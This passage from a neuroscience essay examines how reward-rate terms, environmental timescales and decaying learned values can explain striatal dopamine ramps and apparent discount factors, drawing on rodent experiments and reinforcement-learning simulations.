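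Another of their experiments shows how a large rate term can slow learning. Three tones signalled a 75, 25 or 0 per cent chance of reward, and some rewards came without a tone. After 15 days of training, dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum dipped after the 0 per cent tone, but in the ventral striatum it still rose after all three tones.

The rats received about one reward every 50 seconds. In a neural-network model, the researchers gave the ventral striatum a horizon of 1,000 seconds. At that horizon, the rate term is about 20 rewards, while the tones differ in value by less than one reward. At a horizon of 10 seconds, the rate term is about 0.2 rewards. The long-horizon part of the model was slow to tell the tones apart, as the rats' ventral striatum was, but it eventually learned to respond negatively to the 0 per cent tone. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the horizon affects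 how reward rate enters the errors during learning but not afterwards.

### Other explanations for the ramps

If rising dopamine doesn't reflect discounting, we can't reliably use it to distinguish value from reward rate. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that whether dopamine ramped up depended on the gap between trials. Mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. Dopamine ramped up during the tone only if the pitch changed steadily and the gap between trials averaged 8 seconds rather than 55.

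The ramps appeared on the first day with short gaps between trials and disappeared on the first day after the researchers lengthened the gaps. Within the short-gap condition, ramps also tended to be weaker after longer gaps. Nine mice that ran along a virtual corridor for reward also had ramps only when the gaps were short, though the change took longer.

A value function with a fixed discount factor of 0.56 per second would barely change between these conditions, because the next trial's reward is too far away in both to add much value. Floeder and colleagues instead propose that dopamine helps animals look back for the causes of a reward, and that animals keep a shorter memory of past events when events are frequent. In their model, a short memory produces a dopamine ramp without discounted value.

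The shorter gaps also raised the reward rate nearly fourfold, since rewards came about every 17 seconds instead of every 64. A researcher who varied reward rate in this way could mistake a change in memory for a response to reward rate. The result also makes the discount factors estimated from the virtual track less reliable, because those estimates assume that discounting explains the ramps. It matters less for the estimates from the odour task, which didn't use ramps.

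In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) keep the prediction error but let learned values fade over time. Errors then never disappear, because each trial has to restore what the values have lost. In one simulation, an agent passes through five states before a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 0.15 and values that fade by 1 per cent per step. Each value loses about 5 per cent per trial and each update adds back 15 per cent of the error, so the error settles at about a third of the value. The errors rise from about 0.08 in the first state to 0.26 in the last, even though there is no discounting (γ = 1).

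The values also look discounted. Each is about 0.74 times the next, so a researcher could estimate a discount factor of 0.74 for an agent that doesn't discount. If the values faded by 2 per cent per step, the estimate would be about 0.59. Neurons that differ only in how fast their values fade could therefore appear to have different discount factors. But this simple version produces only upward ramps, so it doesn't explain the 32 neurons whose firing fell along the virtual track.

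Kato and Morita attribute differences between regions of the striatum to different rates of fading, and report that a network with fading values also reproduces the effect of the gap between trials. Their explanation would change the scaling test too. For a learner with one estimate for all states, fading limits the rate term to approximately

ρ/(1−γ + κ/α),

where κ is the fraction lost per step and α is the learning rate. With κ = 0.01 and α = 0.15, the rate term is 6ρ at γ = 0.9 and 13ρ at γ = 0.99, and it can't exceed 15ρ. The value signal grows by a factor of 2.2 instead of 10.

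Fading also leaves a lasting response in the prediction error. Adding 0.1 to every reward would raise this learner's error by 0.04 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.087 at γ = 0.99, even with a separate value function for each discount factor. Neurons that share a value function and don't forget are predicted to show similar increases, of 0.051 and 0.095. The models differ more clearly at γ = 0.5, where the error would fall with a shared value function but rise by about 0.01 with fading values.
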